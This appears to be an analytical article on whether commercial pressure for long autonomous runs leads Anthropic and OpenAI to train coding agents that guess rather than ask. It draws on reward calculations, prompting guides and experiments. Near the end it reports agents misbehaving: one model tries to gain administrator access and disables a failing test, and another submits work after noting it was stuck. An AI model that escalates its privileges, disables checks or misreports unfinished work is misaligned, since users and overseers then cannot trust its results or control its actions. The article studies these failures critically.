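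Liability is a less straightforward restraint. Anthropic's terms of service limit what it owes for its models' actions, so if an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer may bear much of the loss, which weakens Anthropic's financial reason to prevent the deletion. But the company warns that it could still be liable in some cases and, in a summary of the risks quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". The contractual protections probably matter least in cases like the September incidents, where the owners of the systems had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

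A serious incident could also reduce Anthropic's sales. Morningstar's analyst describes its revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Some large customers have committed to a minimum, but many others can use Claude less the next day. Anthropic might also have to withdraw or retrain a model, which it warns would come "at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). In October, the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information about the safety and security of Anthropic's products. The demand could lead to changes in how the company tests and releases its models.

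Some customers choose a product because they can control it. According to Rijo, Anthropic tells investors that businesses pick Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty. Replit's promise of separate databases after the 2025 deletion suggests that its customers also want control.

Customers who want more control may still accept long runs. A bank that would never leave an unrestricted agent alone overnight might leave one running in a sandbox with no access to customer data. Anthropic marketed auto mode as a safer way to start a large task and walk away. Developers have a strong commercial reason to build such restrictions, because the restrictions let them sell more autonomy. They have less commercial reason to make the agent stop and ask. Customers who have gone to bed may resent a question at midnight, and they may never find out that an agent made a bad choice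 because it didn't ask.

### Stated and inferred motives

Krieger linked long autonomous work to AI's economic impact. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase revenue. It also said it introduced the weekly limits partly because some people ran Claude Code around the clock.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have advertised long runs mainly for publicity. A prospective customer can understand "thirty hours" without knowing anything about benchmarks, and it sounds better than a rival's seven. Selling more tokens is another possible motive, but this is an inference, and neither company appears to have given it as a reason. It fits OpenAI poorly in 2025, because the advertised models were at first available only through subscription plans. It fits Anthropic better, but Anthropic's cuts in cost per task suggest that it cares more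 about how much work customers delegate than about how many hours each job takes.

The claim that these incentives changed how the models behave is also an inference. A company can want its agents to work longer without training them to avoid questions, and customers' complaints about wasted money give it a reason not to train them that way.

How Anthropic weighs these pressures depends heavily on its founders. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests with the responsible development of AI. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board, so investors who want faster growth cannot easily force the company to weaken its safeguards. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company's talent would have to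 go even further towards "double- and triple-checking" that its systems are safe, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

But each founder holds more than 200 million shares, worth over $16 billion at the offering price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares eventually, though the pledge is not binding.

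## How post-training can reward finishing over asking

Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to make their agents work alone for longer, but those reasons affect a model's behavior only if they change how the company trains or instructs it. Neither company publishes the rewards it uses to train models on coding. The general method is public, though, and a short calculation shows when it would teach a model to ask questions rather than guess.

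### Attempt, test, reward, update

In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model receives a task, such as a bug report and a copy of the project, and works on it with tools like those in a real product. When it stops, a program runs tests on its code and assigns a reward, often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well.

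In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a vaguely worded task. In six of them it guesses what the user wants, and four of those guesses pass the tests and get a reward of 1. In the other two attempts it stops to ask, but the training environment contains no user to answer, so they end with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the algorithm reinforces the four successful guesses and discourages the two questions as much as the two wrong guesses.

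A developer doesn't need to want this result. It follows from training on tasks that have automatic tests but nobody to answer a question.

### When asking earns more than guessing

Suppose that a model in training earns a reward of 1 for each success and can either guess what the user wants or ask. A guess is right 60% of the time, so guessing earns 0.6 on average. With an answer from the user, the model succeeds 95% of the time, but the developer subtracts 0.1 because the question takes up the user's time. Asking therefore earns 0.85 on average, and the model learns to ask. If nobody answers and the attempt ends there, asking earns 0, and the model learns to guess.

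If the developer instead let the model continue after an unanswered question, the model would still have to guess, and it would also receive the 0.1 penalty for asking.

A penalty for wrong guesses changes the result again. If a wrong guess costs d = 2, guessing earns

p − (1 − p)d = 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

and the model does better by stopping, even though nobody will answer.

| Training environment | Guessing earns | Asking or stopping earns |
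|---|---|---|
| A user answers | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Nobody answers and the attempt ends | 0.60 | 0 |
| Nobody answers and the model then guesses | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Nobody answers, and wrong guesses cost 2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| A user answers, and wrong results cost 2 | −0.20 | 0.75 |

Real training could mix these environments. If an unanswered question ends the attempt, asking beats guessing only when users answer more than 71% of questions. If the model can continue without an answer, the threshold drops to 29%.

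Longer tasks do not by themselves make guessing more attractive. Suppose the model has to get three such choices right to complete a task. Guessing succeeds 22% of the time, while asking three questions earns about 0.56 after the deduction for asking. Asking is now more than twice as good as guessing if someone answers. If nobody does, the first question still ends the attempt with no reward. The reward design therefore matters more than the length of the run.

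In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how penalizing wrong answers affects a small model that solves grade-school math problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred the penalty. As above, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the penalty is below p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The model was 70.1% accurate before training, so the threshold was 2.34. With penalties of a quarter and four-fifths of the threshold, the trained models declined to answer only 1% to 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times the threshold, they declined at least 99%, including every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training.

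With a penalty 1.25 times the threshold, the model should have learned to give up, but it still answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy had risen during training past 75%, the level above which answering earns more reward on average than giving up at that penalty. The same could happen in the coding example, where guessing would again earn more reward on average once p exceeds two-thirds. This model was slightly selective, declining 11% of the problems it had often failed before training and 1% of the rest. Still, a penalty looks like a crude way to produce good judgment, since a small one changed little and a large one made the model decline work it could do. The experiment also included no one who could answer a question.

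### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about training

OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and said it had trained the model on complex engineering work such as building whole projects, debugging and large refactors. It said the model combined two skills, working with developers in interactive sessions and "persistent, independent execution on longer tasks". For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, OpenAI trained the model to work through compaction and also used tasks such as creating pull requests and answering questions about code. It added tasks "designed to make it a better collaborator" in the command-line product.

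These descriptions cover the tasks but not the rewards. OpenAI does not say whether anyone in the training environment could answer a question, or how asking one affected the model's reward. Being a better collaborator might include asking, but it could also mean giving clearer updates. OpenAI did train Codex-Max to leave a simulated user's edits alone. This shows that OpenAI could reward something other than finishing, and that it could include a simulated user, who could also answer questions.

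Anthropic has disclosed more about how it trains Claude to ask. In February 2026, it wrote that "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks" and encouraged other developers to do the same. In a later post on trustworthy agents, it said it trains Claude in ambiguous scenarios and reinforces "Claude's choice to pause, rather than to assume". It acknowledged that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops may misread what the user wanted.

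Anthropic's constitution, its main statement of how Claude should behave, also favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic published the current version in January 2026 and says the document "plays a crucial role in our training process".

Anthropic's disclosures show that it rewards some pauses, but not how much. If ambiguous scenarios make up a small share of training and most coding tasks have no user to ask, the model could learn to ask in situations like those scenarios and guess everywhere else.

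Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and Anthropic presents this as a sign of the training's effect. But complex tasks also give a model more to ask about, so a model without this training might show the same pattern. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to compare Claude with a version not trained on the ambiguous scenarios.

### Instructions to persist and instructions to stop

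Developers can also change how often a model asks questions by changing its prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, offers an optional sample prompt for customers who want more autonomy and fewer clarifying questions. It includes the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". This suggests that GPT-5 still tended to ask questions after training, since the instruction would be useful only if it did.

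In a short 2025 guide to coding with GPT-5, OpenAI advised developers to specify when the model should check in with the user. However, its example was a prompt telling the model not to ask for confirmation, because it "can always adjust later". That instruction is reasonable only for actions the user can undo.

OpenAI's advice for its general-purpose models later gave questions a larger role. The sample prompt for ambiguous requests in the *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* calls for one to three precise questions or a set of clearly labeled interpretations. A sample prompt in the 2026 *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells the model to ask "good questions when the problem is blurry" and to be decisive once it knows enough.

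The advice for coding agents puts more emphasis on finishing. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which is undated but covers GPT-5.3-Codex, recommends a prompt developed from the default one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under the heading "Autonomy and Persistence", the prompt instructs the model to make reasonable assumptions and not to "end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". OpenAI lists the passages on autonomy and persistence among the most critical parts of the prompt.

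The same prompt also requires the model to "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed" if it notices unexpected changes that it did not make. It may not use certain destructive commands unless the user requests or approves them, and it should stop with a summary and any necessary questions if it keeps rereading or editing the same files without progress. Letting the model act on assumptions but not run destructive commands unasked is sensible for supervised work, because wrong assumptions in code are usually easier to undo than lost files. But in an overnight run, a colleague's harmless edit could halt the agent until morning.

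OpenAI says it tuned the prompt on internal evaluations for qualities that included correctness and "bias for action". It recommends even more autonomy for evaluations, "though in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". Developers who choose training methods by benchmark scores may therefore select for models that ask less than customers would like. In *Prompting*, its general documentation for Codex, OpenAI advises users to break complex work into smaller steps, which are easier for Codex to test and for people to review. Users who follow this advice will have fewer very long runs.

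Anthropic may give Claude Code similar instructions. Milco writes in *Proceed Without Asking* that Claude revealed a paragraph of its system prompt stating that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task" and instructing it to carry out reversible actions without asking, stopping only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco objected that users often are available to answer. Claude's account is weak evidence, because a model can misreport its instructions and Anthropic may use different prompts in different modes. If the report is accurate, though, Claude would have been told that nobody could answer its questions, even if it had learned to ask when someone can.

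### Experiments that changed the reward

Rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it not to admit uncertainty, and the clearest evidence of this comes from mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small open models on competition problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). The instructions invited the models to reply "I don't know", but every problem in the standard training had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. Standard training could reduce refusal rates on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. On one set of such problems, all four trained models refused at most 2% of the time.

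The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing them. Refusal rates on the same set rose to between 73% and 90% for three of the models but stayed at 1% for the fourth and smallest. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about five points on four of the five tests and by up to ten on the fifth, which had only 40 questions. A modest change in the training problems thus had a large effect, although refusing a math problem is simpler than deciding when to interrupt a programmer.

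In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to ordinary coding. They made the descriptions of real software bugs vaguer and trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions that needed to change. A simulated user had the full description and could answer the model's questions. The researchers added 0.05 to the reward if every question was easy for the user to answer. They subtracted 0.1 for each question the user could not answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to do extra work. A third component of the reward covered the user's preferences about how the agent should communicate.

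The researchers also trained versions without some of these parts. The interaction score below is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user. If the agent guessed wrong without asking anything, the session counted as requiring a lot of effort.

| Reward | Finding the right functions | Interaction | Following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
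| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and question quality | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding only the task made the model much better at the task and worse at following preferences, while its interaction score barely changed. Rewarding the task, interaction and preference-following together gave almost the same task performance and much better interaction. The share of vague prompts on which the model asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100%. The share stayed low for precise prompts, so the model had learned something about when to ask.

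Without the reward for question quality, the model asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible for the user to answer. A reward for finishing therefore doesn't always suppress questions. If a user is available and questions carry no penalty, the model can learn to rely on the user too much. The cost c in the calculation above is meant to prevent this.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the trained model could fix the bugs, a task it had not practiced. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% with vague prompts and fell from 55.8% to about 53% with precise ones. This is decent evidence that one model can learn both to ask and to carry on alone, though it does slightly worse when the instructions are already clear. But the researchers limited each attempt to about 65,000 tokens, and a thirty-hour run could produce millions, so the result may not hold for runs that long.

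Another experiment rewarded the questions themselves. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five necessary pieces of information from each of a set of software and database tasks, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks. The model earned 0.3 for each question about something missing, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward for the share of the missing information it found. Under the per-question scores alone, asking raised the expected reward whenever the chance of a useful answer exceeded 25%.

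The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned a fairly general skill. The researchers tested it on only 30 new tasks of each type. They also did not reward it for completing tasks, so the study does not show how to balance asking questions against continuing to work.

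### Asking before the run starts

A developer could avoid the conflict between asking and running unattended by having the agent ask all its questions first. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to do this, rewarding it for questions that concerned useful information and that a user could realistically answer. Removing information from bug reports had cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. When the new model asked the questions, the agent succeeded 36.8% of the time, matching its result when GPT-5 asked them. The new model asked an average of 3.0 questions, and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

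A user could answer three questions in the evening and leave the agent to work overnight, but some problems appear only after the work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, its questions covered 11% of the missing information, compared with 61% when it had full access. Early questions help, but an agent on a long run still needs to recognize when it later reaches a decision the user should make.

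### Agents that know they are stuck

Released models often fail to ask for information they need. On the software tasks in the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 69.1% of the time when it had all the information and three tries, but only 9.4% of the time when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 67.3% to 2.0%. The benchmark is strict, because an agent must find every missing piece to pass. An agent with an even chance of finding each of four pieces would find all four in one attempt in 16. But the models also found few of the individual pieces, about a third for Opus 4.6 and a quarter for GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

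Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied obstacles that an agent can't remove by itself, such as a folder it has no permission to edit. They ran eight models on repair tasks with a limit of 80 steps. Across the benchmark, agents took about 7.5 steps on average to see enough evidence of the problem. In the runs that needed outside help, 98.6% of agents gathered that evidence, but about a third continued until they reached the step limit. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 but kept trying to edit the folder, attempted to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test.

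The researchers plausibly attribute this behavior to training for completion, but they did not train any models, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of the prompt and tools. When they gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions for using it, the share that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Requests for unsafe actions after the evidence was clear also fell, from 3.89% to 0.68% of runs. Most of the models could evidently stop when they had a clear option to do so. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, however, so differences between models also matter.

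This is encouraging for customers because adding such a tool takes far less work than retraining a model. In an overnight run, the agent would still have to wait for help, but it would leave an explanation instead of hours of failed attempts.

### From launch claims to training priorities

A critic of the launch claims could argue that once one company advertises seven hours, its rivals have to beat that number, so they train their models to persist, which makes the models ask less. Each step is possible, but some have more evidence than others.

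The claims created some competition over hours, because reporters compared the numbers. But OpenAI's claim of more than 24 hours did not beat the thirty hours Anthropic had already advertised. Anthropic's thirty-hour claim came only two weeks after OpenAI's seven-hour one, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have trained Sonnet 4.5 in response. Neither company appears to have described a rival's figure as a target.

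There is better evidence that long runs were a training priority, at least at OpenAI, which says it trained Codex-Max for them. It is harder to show that the advertising led to the training, because a company can announce a record run only after training the model that performed it. OpenAI's earlier claim might have encouraged it to train for even longer runs, or OpenAI might have planned that training all along. Developers can also lengthen runs with a better harness, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5.

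The argument is weakest where it connects longer runs to fewer questions. Agents do seem to ask too little, but the problem predates the launch claims of 2025. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that coding agents did not ask about incomplete instructions unless a prompt encouraged them to, even though answers improved their results by up to 74%. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, so the launch claims cannot have caused the problem in those models, though they may have given developers less reason to correct it in later ones.

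Convenience better explains the early habit of training on automatic tests. They are easy to run millions of times, while a realistic simulated user is harder to build and can give bad answers. Standard coding benchmarks have the same bias against asking, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores as well as one that asks. Developers could therefore end up with a model that rarely asks, even if they never considered how long it would run.

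Customers' needs could also explain both the claims and the training. If someone leaves an agent to work for the evening and it stops after five minutes to ask a question, it does nothing more until they return. Such customers would want persistent models, and developers would train for persistence and advertise it. OpenAI's optional prompt for more autonomy fits this account, as does the revenue that developers gain when customers delegate more work.

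But customers do not always want persistence. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with three models on 100 bugs. The researchers' own model, which was smaller than GPT-5, asked questions in 98% of sessions. Participants rated the number of questions as about right 79% of the time, though some found the questions excessive or generic. They complained more often that GPT-5 asked too few. Participants rated the two models almost equally overall (3.75 and 3.79), although GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems and the smaller model solved 71%. The participants were at their keyboards, so they had less reason to resent a question than someone who had left an agent running overnight.

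Customer demand and the convenience of automatic tests seem to explain more of the models' behavior than the launch claims do, although the claims may have reinforced both. Developers responding mainly to customers would try to reduce useless persistence as well as useless questions. Anthropic's training on ambiguous tasks and OpenAI's instructions to stop when an agent makes no progress suggest that both companies are trying to do so. A company that cared mostly about advertising longer runs would have less reason for either measure.

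Anthropic and OpenAI could test whether the pursuit of longer runs has made their models worse at asking questions, probably with data they already have. They could publish the share of coding tasks in training where someone answers the model's questions, and how often successive models ask questions on the same set of ambiguous tasks. The case would be much stronger if models asked less often when a company began training for longer runs, and the questions they stopped asking were useful.
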